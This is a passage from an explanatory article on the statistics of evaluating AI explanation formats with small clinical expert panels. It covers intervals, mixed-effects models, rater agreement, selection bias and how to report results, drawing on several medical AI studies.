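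Chance may account for much of the rest. To calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r among n people, researchers usually transform r:

z = atanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For r = −0.74 and ten people, this gives −0.95 ± 0.74, or −1.69 to −0.21. Transforming these limits back with tanh gives correlations from about −0.93 to −0.21, so the true relationship could be very strong or quite weak. The researchers also examined many other characteristics, such as age, experience and attitudes to AI, and only three overlapping questions about the explanations were significantly related to improvement. The more relationships researchers test, the more likely one is to look strong by chance.

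With 86 doctors, an observed correlation of zero would have a confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.21. Both studies could therefore be right if self-reported usefulness and behaviour are weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.2 in magnitude. This comparison is rough because the studies measured different outcomes.

Both correlations compare people who saw the same kind of explanation, so they show whether the clinicians who rate an explanation highly are the ones who benefit from it. A developer choosing between a chart and a text needs to know whether the format with the higher rating helps more. If everyone rated the chart one point higher because it looks better, and people who gave higher ratings within each format also improved more, ratings would predict who benefits, but the chart could still help less than the text. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, one format improved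 radiologists' accuracy more than the others, but the radiologists rated all three as similarly helpful.

### Confidence and trust

Explanations can change what experts feel without changing how they use a model. In the fetal age study, average confidence rose from 3.18 out of 5 without help to 3.33 with predictions and 3.39 with explanations. Weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 when explanations were added, but the change was not significant. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10. Both changes were towards less trust, but neither was significant.

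Confidence rose significantly in the last stage (p = .014), but the rise was tiny and the test probably overstates the evidence. The researchers must have treated the 650 ratings as separate observations, although each of the ten clinicians gave 65 of them. The paper reports a p-value far below .001 for the earlier rise, which the same test cannot produce from only ten pairs of averages. Practice may explain part of the rise in the last stage, because the explanations always came last.

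In the last stage, clinicians who found the explanations helpful rated their confidence 2 or 4 more often and 3 less often. Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that these clinicians were using the explanations to decide when to be confident. This would be valuable only if the estimates they rated 4 were more accurate than those they rated 2, and the paper doesn't report this comparison.

Average confidence can hide this kind of improvement. Suppose two physicians each get seven of ten diagnoses right. One reports 70% confidence in every diagnosis, while the other reports 85% for the seven right ones and 35% for the three wrong ones. Both average 70%, but only the second physician's confidence shows which diagnoses need another look.

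A much larger study of skin disease, published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, found this pattern in physicians and a more worrying one in laypeople. Orson Xu of Columbia University led the study, which had nearly 800 participants according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, laypeople judged whether moles were cancerous, while clinicians had the harder job of listing possible diagnoses for skin diseases. The AI gave its prediction alone or with similar images, a heat map or an explanation written by a language model.

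DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that with written explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right and fell by 21.1% when it was wrong. When they saw only a wrong prediction, their accuracy fell by 14.6%. If the figures for written explanations are percentage points relative to working alone, an AI that gives them helps laypeople on average only if it is right in more than about 61% of cases (21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1)). The explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers.

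Zewe reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. One likely reason is that vague explanations are hard to contradict. Anyone can check a picture to see whether a mole has a jagged left edge, but "the lesion has concerning features" gives the reader nothing specific to check. A panel that rates how convincing explanations are may therefore give the least specific ones the highest ratings.

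Clinicians were much harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved most, by 25.8%, when they saw the prediction alone, compared with 17.7% when a written explanation came with it. According to DHInsights, this difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the explanations did harm, but it also gives no evidence that they improved diagnosis. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this benefit, and might still have missed it after checking average confidence.

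The physicians' resistance to errors depended on when the AI gave its advice. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion deferred to it more, particularly when it came with a written explanation. Medical students also deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. This comparison between students and doctors is useful evidence about experience, because the difference between physicians and laypeople may partly reflect their different tasks.

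### Who finds a tool helpful

An expert's rating also depends on how much help she needed. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 doctors, nurses and other professionals to test an earlier tool that recommended whether to admit patients with both cancer and COVID-19 to hospital. The participants first decided on five invented patients using only the tool's score and recommendation. For five more, they also saw an explanation, made up of a SHAP bar chart and a plot that showed the patient among earlier ones.

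On average, explanations did not significantly change satisfaction, trust or understanding, but individual opinions changed in both directions. About a third of the participants were more satisfied with the explanations, and almost a quarter were less satisfied. Equal numbers found the tool more helpful and less helpful for making safe decisions. Ratings of its help with decisions they were unsure about came closest to a significant improvement (p = .056).

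Participants with less expertise found the tool more helpful (r = −0.48, p = .02). With 23 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to −0.09, and the study tested many correlations. Participants were rating the score shown without an explanation, so the result concerns the value of the advice rather than of explaining it. Still, it suggests that junior doctors may rate the same tool higher than consultants would. Developers should report ratings by level of experience and avoid comparing formats rated by different groups.

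Finding a tool helpful did not protect people from its mistakes. For two patients, the tool wrongly recommended discharge because its score reflected only the severity of COVID-19, not complications of cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong recommendation when they saw the score alone, and 11 followed it when they saw an explanation. Each condition had only one such patient, so this difference is not good evidence that explanations helped. A SHAP chart is also poorly suited to revealing this type of error because it shows only the inputs the model used, not dangers the model has no input for.

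Decision times may indicate how participants used the explanations. When participants agreed with the tool, their median decision time was 48 seconds with the score alone and 38 seconds with an explanation. When they disagreed, it rose from 61 seconds to 84. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations reassured people who already agreed and made the others think longer. But the cases with explanations always came second, so practice could explain the faster agreement, and the slower disagreement was not statistically significant. A rating of helpfulness might reflect either reassurance or careful thought, so there is good reason to record decisions and times as well.

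### Asking about one decision

A self-report is easier to check if it concerns one decision and the expert gives it right after making that decision. A clinician who is asked "Were the explanations useful?" has to combine what she remembers of several patients with her general opinion of AI. If she is asked "Did the explanation change your decision about this patient?", researchers can compare her answer with the record. They can then ask which part of the explanation mattered and whether it led her to accept or reject the advice.

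In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' judgments of the sources cited for a particular answer were closely related to whether they resisted the model's errors. This gives some support for asking specific questions, but the study did not compare these judgments with general ratings, so it can't show how much the specific wording helped.

Researchers can add such a question to a study in fixed stages. Suppose the 12 experts on the invented panel decide whether to admit each of six patients, first alone, then with the prediction, and finally with an explanation in one of the three formats. After the last decision, they say whether the explanation changed their mind. The 72 answers might look like this:

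| Expert's answer | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The explanation changed my decision" | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| "It did not change my decision" | 1 | 1 | 54 |

Here the experts' reports are good evidence that the explanations influenced their decisions. Of the 16 decisions that experts said had changed, 14 had, compared with two of the other 56. Nine of those 14 changes were for the better and five for the worse, but chance alone would often produce a split that uneven, so the reports are weak evidence that the decisions improved.

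The most useful behavioural measure alongside the self-report is the change between the second and third decisions, counted separately for right and wrong outputs. For numerical estimates, researchers can record the change in error and whether reliance was appropriate. As a control, the last stage should again show only the prediction in some cases.

This requires a right answer, which many treatment decisions lack. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* avoids this problem by using clearly dangerous advice. The researchers invented recommendations for a simulated AI system and defined the unsafe ones as extreme under- or overdoses of fluid or vasopressor. They could then measure how often physicians stopped an unsafe dose even though nobody could name the ideal one. The method tests only for gross errors, and the researchers acknowledge that their conservative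 definition of unsafe doses may overstate how well physicians stop bad advice.

Experts should not know in advance which outputs are wrong or how many are wrong. Chanda and colleagues invited physicians to evaluate a decision-support tool without mentioning that some of its answers and citations were incorrect. Researchers who withhold this information should disclose it at the end, as the intensive care team did, so that their invented errors don't affect physicians' opinions of real systems.

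An expert may ignore the explanation and still decide correctly, so a correct decision doesn't show that she checked it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* recommends recording where people look, because neither their ratings nor their decisions show whether they went back to the original image. A developer with a small panel can get some of this information without special equipment by putting the explanation and the patient's data on separate screens and recording when the expert opens each one. If she says the explanation helped her catch an error but she never opened it, the developer shouldn't count her answer as evidence for that explanation format.

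## What a small expert panel can show

Studies in this field often use panels of five to twelve experts, and researchers draw very different conclusions from them. Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) asked five clinicians to rate SHAP charts for a model of diabetes remission (*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*). Cheong, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed nine haematologists and laboratory technologists 18 blood cells, each with the model's classification and an explanation (*Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*). In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians judged explanations of predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) asked twelve cardiologists about reports that a language model had written from SHAP values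 for single heartbeats (*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*).

| Panel | Main result | How the researchers describe it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 clinicians | Averages from 3.60 to 4.60 out of 5 on seven statements | "Hypothesis-generating" |
| 9 laboratory staff | Agreed with the explanation in 96.9% of judgments | The explanations are "clinically viable" |
| 10 clinicians | Preferred SHAP overall | SHAP and a decision-tree method are "strong candidates", but the findings may not generalize |
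| 12 cardiologists | 11 said the reports increased their trust | "Exceptional", but also "formative" |

### Intervals for a handful of answers

A confidence interval shows how far the panel's result may be from the result for all comparable experts, if the panel is a random sample of them. For a share p of n people, the usual textbook interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). With 11 of 12 cardiologists agreeing, it runs from 76% to an impossible 107%. The Wilson interval works better for small panels:

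(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 11 of 12 (91.7%), the Wilson interval is 0.816 ± 0.170, or about 65% to 99%. Khalid and colleagues used a slightly more cautious method and report 61.5% to 99.8%. Most cardiologists would probably agree that the reports increase their trust, but a third might not. Nine of the 12 said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The interval for that answer starts at 42.8%, so the survey doesn't show that most cardiologists would be comfortable. Even if all 12 had agreed, the Wilson interval would have started at 76%.

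Cheong and colleagues used Wilson intervals to calculate how many of their nine participants had to agree with an explanation before they could infer majority support among similar staff. They needed eight, because seven of nine gives a lower limit of only 45%. Seventeen of the 18 explanations met this threshold.

Choices between two formats must be similarly lopsided to reach significance. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each expert were equally likely to prefer either format. With ten experts, a 9–1 split has a two-sided p-value of 2 × (10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.02, while 8–2 gives 0.11, so at least nine have to prefer the same format for a significant result. If 80% of all experts prefer the text, a panel of ten has only a 38% chance of including at least nine who do. A panel of five can't reach significance, because even a 5–0 split has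 a p-value of 0.06.

### Why many ratings are not many observations

Researchers often try to make up for a small panel by asking each expert more questions. This gives a better picture of those experts' opinions but little information about anyone else's, because the number of experts stays the same.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, five infectious disease specialists gave ten answers each and preferred SHAP in 36 of the 50 (72%). All five may have chosen SHAP on about seven cases out of ten, or three may have chosen it every time and the other two on only three cases each. The second pattern would make it much harder to predict what a sixth specialist would prefer.

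A rough correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per person and r is how similar one person's answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.5, the 50 answers count as about 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 9 independent ones. The interval around 72% then widens from 58%–83% to about 40%–91%.

The paper also reports p-values below 0.001 for differences in how groups of clinicians rated the Bayesian network, so the researchers must have counted each rating as a separate observation, as in the fetal age study. Ten people can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so if each person counted once, the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2/252, or about 0.008.

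### Experts and scenarios are both samples

A developer usually wants a result that holds for other patients as well as other experts. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain how to allow for both when people respond to a set of faces, words or other items. For a fully crossed study, in which every expert rates every format on every scenario, the variance of the average difference between two formats is

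2 × [σ²_EF / E + σ²_SF / S + σ²_e / (E × S)]

E is the number of experts and S is the number of scenarios. The first variance, σ²_EF, measures how much experts differ in the formats they favour. The second, σ²_SF, measures how much a format's advantage depends on the patient. The last, σ²_e, covers everything else, including inconsistent answers. The formula leaves out how generous each expert is and how easy each patient's case is to explain, because these affect the scores of all formats equally.

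Suppose the three variances are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 on a five-point scale. For the invented panel of 12 experts and six scenarios, the variance is

2 × [0.4/12 + 0.2/6 + 0.6/72] = 0.15

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.39 points. Two formats would have to differ by about 0.85 points for the difference to be statistically significant. In the blood-product study, adding a clinical interpretation raised scores by only about 0.6 points per ESS item.

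A researcher who treats the 72 ratings per format as independent gets a standard error of √(2 × 1.2/72) = 0.18 instead. A half-point difference then looks convincing (p = .006), but with the correct standard error the p-value is about .2. If the formats were equally good, the researcher would find a significant difference about 36% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

| Experts | Scenarios | Ratings per format | Standard error |
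|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 60 | 720 | 0.27 |
| 120 | 6 | 720 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 12 | 288 | 0.27 |

Using ten times as many scenarios reduces the standard error only to 0.27, because the 12 experts still differ in their preferences. Recruiting ten times as many experts instead reduces it no further, because they all judge the same six patients. Doubling both the scenarios and the experts reduces it just as much and requires far fewer ratings.

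Judd and colleagues show that when the items are few, adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real difference only up to a ceiling. In this example, a study with six patients would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a half-point difference, even with an unlimited number of experts. The researchers also offer an online power calculator. They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, which halves the first two variances, so a developer using this example would enter 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.4 and 0.2.

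*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example from 40 people and 40 items. This target doesn't transfer directly to satisfaction ratings. But with the variances above, 40 experts and 40 scenarios would give a standard error of 0.18, the same figure that the mistaken calculation gives for 12 experts and six scenarios.

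*Power, Dominance, and Constraint* (2018) notes that research on perception traditionally uses a few people who each complete many trials. This works well when people respond in much the same way (small σ²_EF), but experts' tastes in explanations seem to vary a lot more.

If the developer only wants to know which format suits these six patients, the scenario term can be left out and the standard error falls to 0.29, but few developers have such a narrow question. Anyone who repeats the study should also choose new patients, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends for psychology. Otherwise, something unusual about the first six patients may produce the same misleading result twice.

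### Fitting a mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model estimates the average difference between formats together with the variation between experts and between scenarios. For the invented panel, it would be

rating = overall average + format + expert + scenario + expert-by-format + scenario-by-format + residual

The format term is a fixed effect because the developer wants to compare these particular formats. The expert and scenario terms are random effects because the developer wants to generalize beyond the experts and scenarios in the study. Researchers can add a term for each pair of expert and scenario, in case a cardiologist finds one patient's prediction especially convincing regardless of format.

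The model needs both "by-format" terms. Without them, it allows only for generous experts and easy patients, and treats all other variation as independent noise. In the example, this would give a standard error of about 0.17, which is as misleading as ignoring the experts altogether. Judd and colleagues describe another common error, which is to analyse the items as though each participant had seen a different set. This ignores variation between items and can produce many false positives.

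An ordinal version of the model doesn't need equal steps between ratings. It assumes that each expert has an underlying level of satisfaction and gives a higher rating whenever that level passes a threshold. The model estimates the four thresholds between the five ratings from the data:

log-odds of a rating above k = format + expert + scenario + expert-by-format + scenario-by-format − threshold k

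A format effect of 0.7 doubles the odds of a higher rating, since e^0.7 is about 2. If a typical expert has a 50% chance of giving the chart at least a 4, she has a 67% chance of giving the text at least a 4.

The ordinal model usually assumes the same spacing between thresholds for all experts, although some people use only the middle of a scale and others only the ends. It also can't locate a threshold well if hardly anyone uses the ratings next to it. With a small panel, researchers should run both versions and be suspicious if the results differ on which format is better.

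Neither version can estimate variances well from so few people. Even if researchers could observe each expert's preference between two formats without error, an estimate of 0.4 for σ²_EF from 12 experts would be compatible with true values from about 0.20 to 1.15. For σ²_SF, an estimate of 0.2 from six patients would be compatible with true values from 0.08 to 1.20. If the true σ²_EF were 1.15, the standard error would be 0.52 instead of 0.39.

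Software sometimes estimates one of these variances as exactly zero. In a small panel, this usually means the data are too sparse to measure the variation, not that all experts have the same preferences. The resulting standard error is too small. Researchers can see how much this matters by repeating the calculation with larger variances taken from earlier studies.

A simpler check is to calculate each expert's average rating of the text minus her average rating of the chart. This reduces the data to 12 numbers, one per expert, which the researchers can plot and analyse with a paired t-test. The result applies only to the six patients in the study, but the test does not treat the data as 72 independent opinions.

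### When experts disagree

The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the explanations rather than from differences between raters or random error. One version counts a rater's tendency to score high or low overall as disagreement, and another ignores it. The second is more relevant to the comparison when every expert rates every format.

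Researchers also need to say whether a reliability figure is for one expert or for the panel's average. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.2, the average of 12 experts has a reliability of 12 × 0.2 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 0.75. A panel can therefore rank explanations fairly consistently even though its members often disagree. But 0.75 greatly overstates how well one cardiologist's rating predicts another's.

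Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It works with any number of raters, allows for missing answers and can count a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Like the kappa for the bowel images, it can be near 0 even when all the experts are satisfied.

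In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians independently rated each case, and none of the five pairs reached a weighted kappa of 0.4, the paper's threshold for moderate agreement. The researchers attribute this to differences in how people perceive explanations. However, every pair consisted of one infectious disease specialist and one emergency physician, so the study can't separate the effect of personal taste from that of specialty.

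The clinicians' preferences may depend on their specialty. Emergency physicians chose SHAP in 44% of cases and the decision-tree method in 36%, whereas the infectious disease specialists chose SHAP in 72%. Clinicians with at least ten years of experience were also almost evenly split, at 48% for SHAP and 44% for the trees. An emergency physician who thought aloud during the survey said that the trees resembled the mental flowcharts used in emergency work. An average across all ten clinicians would hide this possible difference between specialties, just as the average error in the fetal age study hid that explanations seemed to make some clinicians less accurate.

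With five people in each specialty, though, the difference is only a reason to investigate further. With the same rough correction as before, the gap of 28 percentage points has a standard error of about 22. A developer could reasonably keep both formats available and recruit more emergency physicians, but shouldn't yet build a different interface for each department.

High agreement can mislead too, because experts can agree with a recommendation that is wrong. The ten clinicians agreed with the model's recommendation in 86% of cases, even though the researchers had chosen cases so that half the recommendations differed from what had happened to the patient. Even if the clinicians accepted every recommendation that matched, they must have accepted at least 72% of those that didn't. Some of these patients were borderline, so the hospital's original decision may not always have been best.

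### Who joins the panel

Each interval in this section is valid only if the panel represents the experts the developer wants to generalize to. Recruiting more people of the same kind narrows the interval but does not correct a biased selection.

Suppose half of all cardiologists would trust a new report, and that they are three times as likely as the other half to volunteer for the study. Among the volunteers, 75% would trust it. The chance that at least 11 of 12 participants express trust is 0.3% with a random sample but 16% with these volunteers. So if recruitment favoured enthusiasts, the same result is much weaker evidence that most cardiologists would trust the report.

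The participants in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* volunteered, and they all worked at the hospital that supplied the patient data. Staff from that hospital's emergency and infectious disease units co-wrote the paper. Colleagues may be reluctant to criticize a project, and they may find its explanations easier to follow because they know the local patients and tests. The five clinicians who evaluated the diabetes model also came from a single institution. Khalid and colleagues say they recorded the cardiologists' experience, but they don't report it or explain how they found the cardiologists.

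The way experts are selected biases their overall approval more than their comparisons between formats, because an enthusiast may rate every format generously. Comparisons can still be biased, because colleagues who helped design a chart are likely to favour it over the other formats, and people who volunteer for AI research may find technical charts easier to read.

The best remedy for self-selection is to invite experts from a list, such as all cardiologists at three hospitals, instead of asking for volunteers. Someone outside the development team should send the invitations and avoid describing the study as a chance to try an exciting new tool. If only 12 people can take part, four from each of three hospitals will usually be more informative than 12 from one. The researchers can also put one question about attitudes to AI to everyone who declines, to see whether the participants were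 unusually positive.

### What small panels do well

Small panels are good at finding defects. If a share q of experts would notice a defect, the chance that at least one of n experts notices it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A panel of five has a 76% chance of catching a defect that a quarter of experts would notice, and a panel of 12 has a 97% chance.

The five clinicians in the study by Algeffari and colleagues found several problems. Two said a summary plot with a dot for every patient needed more explanation. An endocrinologist warned that clinicians might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. Two wanted to see how blood sugar had changed over several visits instead of a single measurement.

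These comments were more informative than the ratings. Five clinicians rated the statement that the summary plot was easy to understand without technical training. The mean, standard deviation and median of their ratings are possible only if four clinicians gave it a 4 and one gave it a 2. So at least one of the two who said the plot needed more explanation had also agreed that it was easy to understand.

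The most useful result in the blood cell study came from the explanation that the fewest participants agreed with. Only six of the nine agreed with it, because some thought the cell was a reactive lymphocyte, a white blood cell responding to an infection or other trigger. The study had labelled it a large granular lymphocyte. This dispute can't be seen in the average agreement of 96.9%. It was about the categories used to train the model, so redesigning the explanation could not have resolved it.

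Small panels can also reveal a range of reasons for a preference, especially if the researchers choose different kinds of experts. Four cardiologists, four heart failure nurses and four emergency physicians will probably raise more issues than 12 cardiologists from the same department. For a rare disease, even a panel of eight may include a large share of a country's specialists. The results then describe those specialists more precisely than the usual confidence intervals suggest.

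But finding a defect doesn't show how common it is. If two of 12 cardiologists misread a chart, the share of all cardiologists who would misread it could be from about 5% to 45%. If none misreads it, as many as 22% of cardiologists might still do so. A larger panel wouldn't help with defects that experts can't see, such as a plausible explanation that misdescribes the model. Small panels are therefore best used early and repeatedly. Developers can show a format to five experts, fix the defects they find and show the new version to five others, saving a larger sample for the final comparison.

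### What to report

Researchers should report how many experts they invited, how many agreed to take part and how many finished. They should also describe the participants' workplaces, specialties and years of experience, and say who invited them and whether they knew the developers. In a panel from one hospital, a description such as "female endocrinologist with 22 years of experience" may identify someone, so broad categories are safer.

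Researchers should publish every expert's scores, with names replaced by numbers. For the invented panel, a table of only 216 ratings would let readers distinguish a shared mild preference from a strong preference held by a few people. Individual scores also help readers resolve errors, and nine rows of them would resolve an inconsistency in Cheong and colleagues' results. They report that individual agreement ranged from 94.4% to 100%, so nobody rejected more than one of the 18 explanations. But their interval for average agreement, 92.6% to 100%, matches a panel in which one person rejected three. If nobody had rejected more than one, the interval would have been about 94.7% to 99.2%.

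Each main result needs an interval, which for a comparison of formats should be for the difference between them. A developer learns much more from "The text scored 0.5 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 1.35" than from "the difference was not significant", because the interval shows that the text may be much better than the chart or slightly worse.

Finally, researchers should settle the analysis plan before they collect data. Eight questionnaire items and three pairs of formats give 24 possible comparisons. If these were independent and the formats were equally good, the chance of at least one significant result would be 71%. Answers to similar items tend to move together, so the real chance would be lower, but still far above 5%. Researchers should choose one main comparison and decide which sources of variation the model will include and how they will handle incomplete answers.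 They should also state the smallest difference that would change the developer's decision. If that is half a point and the expected standard error is 0.39, the developer will know before inviting anyone that the panel is too small to settle the choice. The developer can then either recruit more experts and add scenarios, or use the sessions to look for defects.
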